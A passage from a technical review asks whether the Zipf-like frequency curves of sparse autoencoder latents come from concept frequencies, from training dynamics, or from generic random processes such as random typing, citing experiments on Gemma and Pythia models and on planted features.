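More common features get more latents, but the number of latents grows more slowly than the feature's frequency. Michaud and colleagues use this result to predict the loss and the number of features that a dictionary covers. A rank exponent for latents can be derived from their result using the model, but it has not been published.

Assume that the latents for a feature divide its occurrences equally and fire one at a time. Each then has the frequency

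f = p_i / n_i ∝ i^(−sc/(1+c))

To find the rank of these latents, add up the latents for features 1 to i. If c is greater than s − 1, the sum grows as

r ∝ i^(1 − s/(1+c)) = i^((c − s + 1)/(1+c))

Solving this for i and substituting it into the expression for f gives

f ∝ r^(−sc/(c − s + 1))

For s = 1.1 and c = 1, the latents' exponent is 1.22, larger than the features' exponent. The table gives more examples.

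| Exponent of features (s) | Latents, c = 0.5 | Latents, c = 1 | Latents, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 1.2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

Tiling, like even splitting, leaves an exponent of exactly 1 unchanged, but it raises exponents above 1. If c were 1, the exponents of 1.00 to 1.20 that Peter and Søgaard measured for latents would correspond to exponents of only 1.00 to 1.09 for features. Since tiling makes curves with exponents above 1 steeper, it cannot explain the shallow Gemma Scope slopes if the features' exponent is above 1.

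### When latents pile up on common features

When c is less than s − 1, however, the loss on each feature falls only slowly as latents are added, so most latents go to the most common features. The number of features covered then grows only as N^((1+c)/s), where N is the number of latents. With s = 1.5 and c = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large covers about five times as many features.

A single feature can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most common feature allowed tiling. With s = 1.5 and a small c, the dictionary covered about 3 million features, and the remaining 97% or so of the latents all went to the most common feature. If those latents shared its occurrences equally, they would form a long flat section on a rank plot.

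If every feature allowed tiling with s = 1.5 and c = 0.05, nearly the whole curve would be flat. Under the same assumption of equal shares, a latent for the most common feature would fire only about twice as often as one for the 10,000th most common. Published curves span several orders of magnitude, so real dictionaries do not tile every feature this way.

Whether tiling happens depends on the shape of the features. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, they measured c at about 0.05. Exponents from language-model scaling suggest, very speculatively, that s is between 1.07 and 1.34, in which case latents would pile up on such features. But real features probably vary in strength, which places points at different distances from the centre. When the training data included this variation, the loss stopped falling once a feature had about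 two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. If all features had the same number of dimensions, each would then get the same number of latents, and the slope of the rank plot would not change.

The decoders of real SAEs also show little sign of extensive tiling. Latents that tile a feature with few dimensions should have neighbours with almost the same decoder direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined more closely, the nearest neighbour was always dead. They leave open whether tiling affects real SAEs, but it currently seems unlikely to be a main cause of the curve.

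### Very frequent latents

The best evidence against the view that training alone shapes the curve concerns the latents at its head, which are active on a large share of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these latents were artefacts, since an SAE is supposed to learn sparse features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests this on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, defining dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens.

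The researchers trained a TopK SAE and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They removed this subspace from the language model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the activations, new ones should have appeared.

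The number of dense latents also levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps. Longer training did not remove them, as it might have if they were a passing stage of optimisation.

A weakness of the control is that dense latents probably account for much more of the variation in the activations than the same number of rare ones, so removing them changes the data more. A control that removed an equal amount of variation would show more clearly whether density itself explains the result. The experiment also covers only one layer, near the end of the model, where there are more dense latents than in the middle layers.

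The Gemma Scope SAE for this layer has about 105 dense latents. They make up only 0.6% of its dictionary but occupy nearly half the width of a logarithmic rank axis. The result about dense latents therefore bears on much of what a reader sees in a rank plot, but provides no evidence about the other 99.4% of latents.

Even if the dense latents reflect real properties of the activations, their frequencies need not match those of concepts. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs that point in opposite directions along the same line. Some dense latents track a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text. Every token has a position, so how often such a latent fires depends on where the SAE sets its threshold.

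Other dense latents seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of latents in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The researchers strengthened one latent or the other while the language model continued a text, then asked a second language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The second model answered "unclear" 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. The frequency of such a latent therefore can't be compared with the frequency of any single concept. The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

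Training still strongly affects the head of the curve. *Circuits Updates* describes replacing the usual sparsity penalty with one that levels off for strong activations. The SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same L0, but they had many more high-frequency latents and were much harder to interpret. Adjusting the new penalty did not solve the problem. The choice of k matters too. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, dense latents became more common from about k = 256 and were numerous at k = 512. With that many latents available per token, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by using the directions of greatest variation on nearly every token.

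These results are compatible with the removal experiment. An SAE learns dense latents only if the activations contain suitable directions, but the sparsity rule affects how many it learns and how often they fire.

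## The view that generic random processes produce the curve

On the generic account, random processes that involve neither concepts nor learning are enough to produce the curve. Ayonrinde's untrained SAE offers some support, since part of its rank plot followed a fitted curve. The argument comes from linguistics, where researchers have disputed since the 1950s whether Zipf's law reveals anything about language.

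### Random typing

Imagine a monkey at a keyboard with K letters and a space bar. Every keystroke is independent. The monkey hits the space bar with probability p and otherwise hits a letter, with all letters equally likely. A word is whatever appears between two spaces. To avoid empty words, assume that the first keystroke of each word is always a letter. For K = 26 and p = 0.2, this gives:

| Word length | Number of possible words | Probability of each word | Last rank |
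|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.77% | 26 |
| 2 | 676 | 0.024% | 702 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 0.00073% | 18,278 |
| 4 | 456,976 | 0.000022% | 475,254 |

Each additional letter makes a particular word 32.5 times as rare, because the monkey has to miss the space bar (probability 0.8) and then hit the right letter out of 26. It also makes 26 times as many words possible. Mandelbrot called this kind of pattern "compensation between two exponentials", as Perline and Perline (2015) recall in *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law*. On logarithmic axes, each extra letter moves the curve ln 26 to the right and ln 32.5 down, so the rank exponent is ln 32.5 / ln 26, or about 1.07. For any K and p,

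s = ln(K / (1 − p)) / ln K = 1 − ln(1 − p) / ln K

The exponent s is always above 1 and approaches 1 as the alphabet grows. The psychologist George Miller, who popularised the model in 1957, assumed that 18% of keystrokes are spaces, roughly as in English, which gives an exponent of 1.06. In a version that Wentian Li published in 1992, the space bar is as likely as each letter, so with 26 letters p is 1/27 and s is 1.01.

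Zipf attributed his law to people's tendency to save effort. In 1953, Mandelbrot derived it from the cost of transmitting information, and random typing was implicit in his mathematics. Miller later concluded that the law follows from the random placement of spaces, "without appeal to least effort, least cost, maximal information".

The model matches the slope better than the rest of the curve. Words of the same length are equally likely, so the rank plot is a staircase. Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin (2020), in *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws*, derived an exact formula for it and described the Zipf–Mandelbrot law as a smoothed version. With K letters, the last word of length n has rank r = (K^(n+1) − K)/(K − 1), so K^n is proportional to r + K/(K − 1). The right-hand ends of the steps therefore follow a Zipf–Mandelbrot law with shift q = K/(K − 1). For 26 letters q is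 1.04, and it is never more than 2. Ayonrinde's fits gave 2.7 for words and 6.8 for latents, so this model does not explain why the head of either curve is so flat.

### Unequal letters

Real letters differ in frequency. Conrad and Mitzenmacher proved in 2004 that the power law still holds when they do, in the sense that the probability of the r-th most likely word stays between two fixed multiples of r^(−s) at all high ranks. Their proof uses analytic number theory. *The Zipf law for random texts with unequal probabilities of occurrence* (Bochkarev and Lerner, 2012) and *The Random Division of the Unit Interval and the Approximate -1 Exponent* (Perline, 2015) give elementary proofs, both based on counting words recursively.

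Let u₁, …, u_K be the probabilities of the letters. The final space multiplies every word's probability by the same factor, so it does not affect the ranking. Let Q(x) be the number of words, including the empty one, whose letters have a combined probability of at least x. Every such word except the empty one starts with some letter i, and its remaining letters must have a combined probability of at least x/u_i. Therefore

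Q(x) = 1 + Q(x/u₁) + … + Q(x/u_K)

Q(x) is also the rank of a word with probability x. Under a power law with rank exponent s, it grows as x^(−1/s) when x becomes small. Substituting this into the equation and dropping the 1, which becomes negligible, gives

u₁^(1/s) + … + u_K^(1/s) = 1

If two letters have probabilities 0.5 and 0.25 and the space bar has the remaining 0.25, the exponent s is 1.44. An exponent close to 1 usually requires a larger alphabet. Perline and Perline prove that s approaches 1 as the alphabet grows if the letter probabilities are the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random points. For 26 such letters and a space probability of 18%, the equation typically gives about 1.07, almost the same as for equally likely letters. According to Perline, several researchers have noticed that English letter frequencies resemble the lengths of the pieces of such a stick.

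Bochkarev and Lerner point out that the power law can fail if each letter depends on the one before. Suppose the keyboard has only "a" and "b", and "b" can be followed only by another "b" or a space. Then there are n + 1 possible words of length n instead of 2^n. Words still become exponentially rarer with length, but the number of possible words no longer grows exponentially, so the curve falls much faster than a power law.

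Limiting word length bends the curve away from a power law, which matters for SAEs. Perline and Perline calculated the probabilities of all 475,255 words of up to four letters, including the empty word, for 26 letters of unequal probability. The 100,000 or so most probable words follow a power law closely. The curve bends down for the rarer words, and the whole distribution looks roughly log-normal. The bend would be hard to see in a sample of text, because the 100,000 most probable words make up 97.4% of the total probability.

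They compare this with the history of city sizes. In 1913, Felix Auerbach reported that the populations of the 94 largest German cities followed a power law. A later study of 25,359 places in the 2000 US census found that the populations of most places fit a log-normal distribution and only the largest followed a power law.

A dictionary also has a limited number of entries, so a process like limited random typing could produce both the straight stretch in Ayonrinde's rank plot and the bell-shaped histogram that Gao and colleagues published. It would not explain why Ayonrinde's straight stretch covers most of the dictionary, when the one in Perline and Perline's example covers only about a fifth of the words.

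### Rich-get-richer growth

In Herbert Simon's model, an author writes a text one word at a time. With probability α the next word is new. Otherwise the author repeats an earlier word, choosing each with probability proportional to how often it has occurred.

The exponent follows from a short calculation that ignores chance. After N words, a word with count m gains (1 − α)m/N, on average, with the next word. Its count therefore grows as N^(1−α), and a word that entered the text at position N₀ now has the count

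m = (N/N₀)^(1−α)

Words that entered earlier are more common, and about αN₀ words entered before this one, so its rank is r = αN₀. Therefore m is proportional to r^(−s), with rank exponent s = 1 − α. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, derive the same exponent while taking chance into account. They trace the idea to Udny Yule, who used it in the 1920s to explain why a few biological genera contain so many species. Later researchers rediscovered it to explain scientific citations and links in networks.

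Simon's model always gives an exponent below 1 when α, the probability that the next word is new, is constant, whereas random typing always gives one above 1. To match the Gemma Scope slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, α would have to be 0.26 and 0.43, which are high rates of new words. If α instead declines with the text's length N, in proportion to N^(−g), the exponent becomes 1/(1 − g), which is above 1. Since α can be constant or declining, the model can match almost any measured exponent, so a match is weak evidence for it.

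Simon's model is also hard to apply to SAEs, where rich-get-richer learning is one proposed cause of the curve. New words keep entering Simon's text, but an SAE has all its latents from the start. An urn model that Andrei Markov studied in 1907 is closer. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Simkin and Roychowdhury show that, in the long run, every share of white balls is equally likely.

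With thousands of colours instead of two, the final shares behave like the pieces of a stick broken at random points. The largest of 24,576 pieces is typically only about 11 times the average. In the earlier Zipf–Mandelbrot example with the same number of latents, the most frequent latent fires almost 400 times as often as the average. Proportional feedback among a fixed set of latents is therefore too weak to produce the curve. Producing it would require stronger feedback, large initial differences, or a supply of new latents, which the revival of dead ones might provide.

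### Products of many factors

A product of many random factors tends towards a log-normal distribution, because its logarithm is a sum to which the central limit theorem applies.

For example, suppose a latent fires only when six independent conditions hold, and each condition is equally likely to have a probability of 1/2 or 1/8. The median latent then fires on one token in 4,096, or 0.024%, and the standard deviation of log frequency is about 1.7. Both values are near those of the log-normal dictionary in the earlier comparison. The conditions could be meaningful, such as "in English" and "about chemistry", or arbitrary boundaries in activation space.

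A small change in the process, such as letting the number of factors vary, can turn the log-normal into a power law. In random typing with unequal letter probabilities, a word's probability is a product with one factor per letter, so the number of factors varies with word length. The probabilities are approximately log-normal among words of a single length but follow a power law when all lengths are combined.

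Another change is to add a minimum. In David Champernowne's model of incomes, which Simkin and Roychowdhury describe, each person's income repeatedly moves up or down by a fixed percentage, and downward moves are more likely. Because no income can fall below a minimum, the distribution settles into a power law. Methods that revive dead latents likewise set a minimum for firing frequencies. If the frequencies of live latents drifted by random percentages during training, they could form a power law for reasons unrelated to the text. Testing this would require measuring how individual latents' frequencies change over time.

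### A broad hidden variable

Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2014), in *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data*, propose a more general explanation. They start from a restatement of the law. Define the energy of an observation as E = −ln P, where P is its probability, so that rare observations have high energy. If r(E) is the number of observations with energy up to E, the share of the data with energy between E and E + dE is the number of additional observations times the probability of each:

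P(E) dE = (dr/dE) e^(−E) dE

Under Zipf's law, rank is proportional to 1/P, which is e^E. The number of items near energy E therefore grows as e^E, while each has probability e^-E, so the total probability is the same at every energy. Zipf's law thus holds exactly when the distribution of energy is flat. The dictionary of 24,576 latents had an equivalent property, because each complete tenfold range of firing frequencies contributed the same amount to L0.

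Most simple distributions are far from flat. The number of heads in 100 coin tosses nearly always has an energy within a narrow range. But a mixture of many narrow distributions with different centres can be broad. English has a few common determiners, such as "the", and many nouns, most of them rare. Aitchison and colleagues found that all words together follow Zipf's law, although no single part of speech does. Part of speech, the hidden variable, accounts for 58% of the variance in energy.

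They prove a stronger result for observations with many components. Suppose each observation is a list of n values, such as which of n nerve cells fired in a short interval, and a hidden variable affects all of them. Energy is then roughly proportional to n, and so is the range over which the hidden variable spreads it. Departures from a flat distribution of energy matter less as n grows, so the curve approaches Zipf's law. This requires that the hidden variable change how unpredictable the values are and that the distribution of energy have no gaps.

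They illustrated this with 30 cells from mouse retinas exposed to flashes of light. Activity patterns pooled across all times followed Zipf's law, but patterns from any one short period after a flash did not. The time since the flash changed how strongly all the cells fired and accounted for 67% of the variance in energy.

The theorem is about the frequencies of whole patterns, not of single cells. If all 30 cells fired equally often, a rank plot of the cells would be flat, even though their joint patterns followed Zipf's law. For an SAE, a pattern would be the set of latents that fire on a token. With 32 active latents out of 24,576, nearly every token probably has a unique pattern, so the patterns could not be usefully ranked by frequency. The theorem therefore does not explain the firing frequencies of individual latents. The simpler point about mixtures may apply to them, because a dictionary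 could contain several groups of latents with different typical frequencies, as a vocabulary contains different parts of speech.

### An illustration with a tree of features

The random-typing argument also applies to dictionaries if their features form a tree. The following example illustrates this, though no one has fitted it to an SAE.

Suppose that every feature splits into b narrower features that are equally common and together cover all its occurrences. Each level of the resulting tree then has b times as many features as the level above, and each feature is 1/b as common. If the dictionary has a latent for every feature at every level, the rank exponent is exactly 1, apart from steps in the curve where features on the same level have equal frequencies.

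Starting with m separate trees flattens the head of the curve, because the ends of the steps then follow a Zipf–Mandelbrot law with q = m/(b − 1). If every feature splits in two (b = 2), seven trees give q = 7, close to Ayonrinde's 6.8. With 12 levels, they contain 28,665 features. If L0 is 32, the seven most general latents each fire on 38% of tokens and the rarest each fire on 0.019%. These values are realistic, although the calculation uses no information about what any feature means.

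The exponent changes if the children's frequencies do not add up to that of their parent. If they add up to h times the parent's frequency, the exponent is

s = 1 − ln h / ln b

If the children overlap slightly, with h = 1.2 and b = 2, the exponent s is 0.74, the same as for one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries. If they leave part of the parent uncovered, s is above 1.

Random typing is a special case in which the parent fires only where none of its children do, as under full absorption. The monkey types "th" at the start of many words, but "th" counts as a word only if a space comes next. The children cover a share h = 1 − p, and the formula for s becomes the one for random typing.

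Someone who believes that latents track concepts could use the same calculation, because animals, dogs and poodles also form a tree. The calculation also requires latents at every level of the tree. If the dictionary contained only the narrowest features, they would all be equally common and the curve would be flat.

### An illustration with random directions

In a second illustration, which has no hierarchy, each latent has a random direction in activation space and fires when the activation's projection onto that direction exceeds a threshold. The projections are assumed to be normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for many high-dimensional distributions, although real activations can depart from it. The thresholds, measured in standard deviations from the mean projection, vary across latents, following a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.7.

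A latent with a threshold of t fires with probability 1 − Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a threshold of 3, that is 0.13% of tokens. One standard deviation lower, at 2.3, it is 1.1%, and one standard deviation higher, at 3.7, it is 0.011%. A modest spread in thresholds thus becomes a hundredfold spread in firing frequency, because the tail of the normal distribution falls so steeply. For a dictionary of 24,576 latents, the rank plot would look like this:

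| Rank | Threshold | Firing frequency | Slope of rank plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 26% | −0.2 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 13% | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 3.8% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.84 | 0.23% | −2.3 |
| 20,000 | 3.62 | 0.015% | −8 |

The curve has a flat head and a steep tail, and its slope passes through −1 in between. On a logarithmic frequency scale, the histogram is bell-shaped, like the one Gao and colleagues published. The curve lacks the long straight stretch in Ayonrinde's plot. This dictionary also has a high L0, about 170.

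The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of thresholds. With a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.7, two thirds of the latents would fire on between 0.07% and 0.26% of tokens, and the curve would not resemble Zipf's law. The illustration shows that random directions can produce a realistic range of frequencies. Whether they do in an actual SAE depends on its activations and thresholds, which researchers can measure, for example by training SAEs with some parts frozen at random values.

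### How well random typing matches real words

Supporters of random typing often compared it with a straight line instead of with real texts. *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) compares it directly with ten English books, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to *Ulysses*. For each book, they generated many random texts with the same number of words. In one version all characters were equally likely, in another the space had its own probability, and in a third each character had its own probability. Some settings came from earlier papers and others from the book itself.

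The tests compared books with random texts on the number of distinct words, the average rank and the standard deviation of the ranks. Every book differed significantly from random typing on all three measures, in every setting. Even the closest match was almost 37 standard deviations away from what random typing would produce. In most settings, the random texts had too many distinct words. Giving the letters unequal probabilities made the curves smoother, but the differences were still visible to the eye.

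This is strong evidence that people do not produce words by random typing, which few researchers believed, but weaker evidence against a generic explanation of the curve. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg acknowledge that they tried only some of the possible settings, and with texts this long, a statistical test can reject almost any simple formula, including Zipf's law itself. Their standard is still useful for SAEs. To explain the curve for latents, a random process must reproduce its head and tail as well as a slope near −1.

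Other objections concern individual words. In random typing, a word's spelling fixes its probability. In the simplest version, all words of the same length are equally common, which is plainly false of English. *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law of abbreviation* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin, 2015) adds the example of homophones, which have the same sounds but can differ in frequency. No random process that builds words from sounds alone could give "time" and "thyme" different frequencies.

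Random typing also produces the wrong distribution of word lengths. With 18% spaces, it produces one-letter words 18% of the time and three-letter words 12% of the time. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (Zanette, 2012) reports shares of about 7% and 22% in *David Copperfield*. According to *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences*, Davis Howes objected in 1968 that Miller's argument assumes a strict ranking of words by length. Giving letters unequal probabilities removes that assumption, but a word's spelling still fully determines its frequency.

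Aitchison and colleagues also found that no part of speech follows Zipf's law by itself, although each should if words came from random typing, which ignores grammar. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, builds an explanation of the law on the same fact. In his simulation, word classes differ greatly in size, and words must be specific enough to distinguish things but general enough to reuse. Together, these two conditions produce Zipf's law, with deviations similar to those in real language, but neither does so alone.

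### Piantadosi's criterion

In *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, Piantadosi (2014) argues that because so many mechanisms can produce Zipf's law, a theory of it should also make new predictions, and researchers should test its assumptions on independent data. Meaning predicts how common a word is. For example, number words become rarer in a similar way in English, Russian and Italian as the numbers get larger, although the languages spell them differently. A process that ignores meaning cannot explain this, even if it reproduces the overall curve. Word frequencies also have reliable structure beyond Zipf's law that the usual plots hide.

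To meet this criterion, a theory of SAE latents must predict which latents are common, as well as how many there are at each frequency. Both illustrations fail it as they stand. In the tree, general features are more common than narrow ones, but the tree doesn't determine which features are general. With random directions, a latent's frequency depends on its threshold, which is unrelated to what the latent responds to.

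The concept-frequency account predicts that a latent for water will fire more often than one for ytterbium, and that the order will change if the text changes. Until someone checks those predictions, the curve supports this account no more than it supports the generic one.

### Random typing as an optimal code

In their 2020 paper, Ferrer-i-Cancho, Bentz and Seguin dispute the usual view that random and optimised processes are opposites. They ask how to assign strings of letters to a set of items so that no two items share a string and the average string is as short as possible. The best solution gives the shortest strings to the most common items, because if an item had a longer string than a rarer one, swapping the two strings would lower the average length.

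Random typing with equally likely letters already satisfies this condition, although nothing in the process favors economy. It produces every possible string of each length, and any shorter word is more common than any longer one, so no other assignment of distinct strings to the same frequencies could make the average word shorter.

The result holds exactly only if all letters are equally likely. Otherwise, some longer words are more common than some shorter ones, and swapping them would save letters. The result also assumes that spaces separate the words. According to the paper, being optimal in this sense does not mean that random typing meets the other requirements of a real language, such as being understandable.

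If a random process can produce an optimal code, then a curve that matches a random process does not show that nothing was optimised, though this is a common inference. SAE training, for example, explicitly minimises a loss. Its sparsity penalty encourages absorption, which gives a tree of features the same structure as random typing. The training and generic accounts could then both be true of the same dictionary, because the first describes what the optimiser did and the second describes the arithmetic of the result.

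### What a null process can establish

*Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the prevailing view that random typing is a null model, not a realistic account of language. A null model shows what the data would look like without the structure of interest. Random typing can serve this purpose even if words and latents don't actually arise that way, as long as it shows that the curve would be unsurprising if they had no meaning.

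How strongly a roughly Zipf-like curve supports the view that latents track concepts depends on how much more likely the curve is if they do than if they don't. Suppose the probability of the curve is 90% if they do and 80% if they don't. Seeing it then multiplies the odds that latents track concepts by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so someone who began at 50% should move to about 53%. If generic processes rarely produced such curves and the second probability were 5%, that person should move to about 95%. Random typing and similar processes are the reason to think the second probability is not small.

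The same calculation shows why a null process that can produce the curve is not evidence against concepts. If the curve is about equally likely with or without concepts, seeing it should hardly change anyone's mind. Real words have meanings and follow Zipf's law, and the monkey's meaningless words follow it too. Linguists know that real words have meanings from studying how people use them, not from the rank plot.

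A null process is also only as convincing as its assumptions. The tree and the random directions both have adjustable parameters, so it is easier to fit them to a curve after the fact. Independent measurements could fix those parameters in advance. If a process with thresholds taken from a real SAE predicted the whole curve, including its flat head and steep tail, concepts would add little to the explanation of the curve's shape. They might still explain which latents are where on it. Templeton and colleagues found evidence for this: common concepts have their own latents and very rare ones do not, which random directions give no reason to expect.

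## Controls with random weights and with known features

Calculations like those for the tree and the random directions show what could produce the curve. Experiments can go further by removing learned concepts or planting features with known frequencies. Several groups have run such experiments, but mostly to test whether SAEs recover meaningful features, so they have published little about how often the latents fire.

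### Random weights in the language model

If the curve depends on what a language model has learned, it should change when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
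- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input) left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control in which the trained model received fresh noise instead of each token's embedding, so that the same token looked different every time it occurred

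The main SAEs used the TopK rule with k = 32 and had 64 latents per activation dimension. To score a latent, a language model wrote an explanation of the text that activated it most strongly. The model then used that explanation to predict whether the latent fired on marked tokens in some passages. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between the trained and random versions of a one-layer model.

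A different measure did separate trained from random models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the examples with the strongest activations and calculated the share of total activation on each vocabulary entry. The entropy of these shares is zero if the latent responds to a single entry, and it grows as activation spreads over more entries. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models. It tended to be lower in random models and did not rise, and it was high in every layer of the noise control.

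Latents from random versions of the largest model responded to single words such as "trainers", "small" and "tasks". Such latents are easy to explain, and their explanations are easy to check, which accounts for the high scores. Only the trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain. One of these, in layer 16, was explained as responding to numbers used as identifiers and scored 0.96.

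### Words survive in a random transformer

A latent that fires on a single token fires about as often as that token appears, and token frequencies are close to Zipf's law. An SAE trained on a model with random weights could therefore have a Zipf-like frequency curve even though the model has learned no concepts. Heap and colleagues do not report firing frequencies, so it is unknown whether their SAEs had such a curve.

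One of their explanations for the interpretable latents leads to the same expectation. Suppose that an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of some sparse features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Changing the directions leaves z unchanged, so every feature is present exactly as often as before. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinearity also produced outputs sparser than their inputs. The outputs were almost as sparse for Gaussian noise as for inputs containing planted features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or create their own.

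Random weights remove what the model learned, but the activations still depend on the words in the text. A Zipf-like curve from a random model would therefore count against the idea that the curve reflects abstract concepts. The concept-frequency account could still be right about simpler concepts, because "this token is 'tasks'" is also a property of the text that a person can count. The noise control is a better null process for the generic account, since its activations carry no information about the tokens. If its latents had a Zipf-like curve, neither words nor concepts in the text could be the reason.

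Latents in random models also don't simply inherit the frequencies of tokens. The SAEs for the largest model have 262,144 latents, and each token activates 32 of them. If every latent fired on only one vocabulary entry, each entry would need 32 latents of its own, and the latents would cover only 8,192 of the roughly 50,000 entries. Many latents must therefore fire on several entries, probably weakly on most of them. The entropy measure covers only the strongest activations, whereas a firing count includes every activation above zero.

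All five versions have the same average frequency, one token in 8,192, because k fixes it. Comparing averages would not help either, since only the shape of the distribution could differ.

### Random weights in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

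- In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- In the soft-frozen baseline, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

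In their summary, the baselines nearly match the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a topic, language or sentiment. Causal editing measures how well changing the latents alters one fact, such as a city's country, without altering others.

These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline does well on everything. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

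| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Small gaps on such benchmarks can be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.016 for automated interpretability, or 0.035 for probing with one latent. By that standard, the interpretability gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is small but real, while the probing gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be chance.

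The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can consist of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. It can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

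A more serious limitation for firing frequencies is that both decoder baselines have a trained encoder. The encoder determines when a latent fires, so a latent with a random decoder direction can still learn to fire on a concept. This may be why interpretability remained so high in the soft-frozen SAE, at 0.88.

Only the frozen encoder makes the firing patterns random. This control comes close to implementing the earlier illustration in which latents with random directions fire above a threshold. Interpretability was much lower here. The score is the share of 100 test passages on which a language model correctly predicts whether the latent fires, so guessing gives 0.5. About 30% of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Trained encoders evidently fire on more recognisable things than random ones, though a random direction sometimes picks out something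 nameable by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues report only one fact about firing frequencies in these SAEs, which is that about 0.1% of latents in the trained SAEs fired on fewer than one token in a million, compared with 0.5% for the frozen decoder and 1% for the frozen encoder. Random encoder directions therefore leave little of the dictionary silent. The average frequency is 0.22% in every version because the researchers chose the L0. A power law, a log-normal and a much flatter curve could all fit these numbers.

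### Planted features with equal and unequal frequencies

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. To match the data, they gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

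In one version, every feature was present on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, feature frequencies ranged from 0.0003% to 6.3%, with their logarithms uniformly distributed. The four designs included Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself.

| Planted frequencies | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
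| Equal | 99.9% | almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Log-uniform | 43% | 7% to 9% |

The three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance with equal frequencies and 71% with unequal ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule, which leaves the optimiser less room to find other solutions. In the log-uniform version, all four designs recovered almost only the most frequent features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered a few more features in the middle of the frequency range but missed some of the most frequent.

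If the SAEs had recovered features strictly from most to least frequent, the three weaker designs would have found only the features present on more than about 3% of inputs. TopK would have found those present on more than about 0.09%, or one input in 1,100. The top 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature occurrences, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

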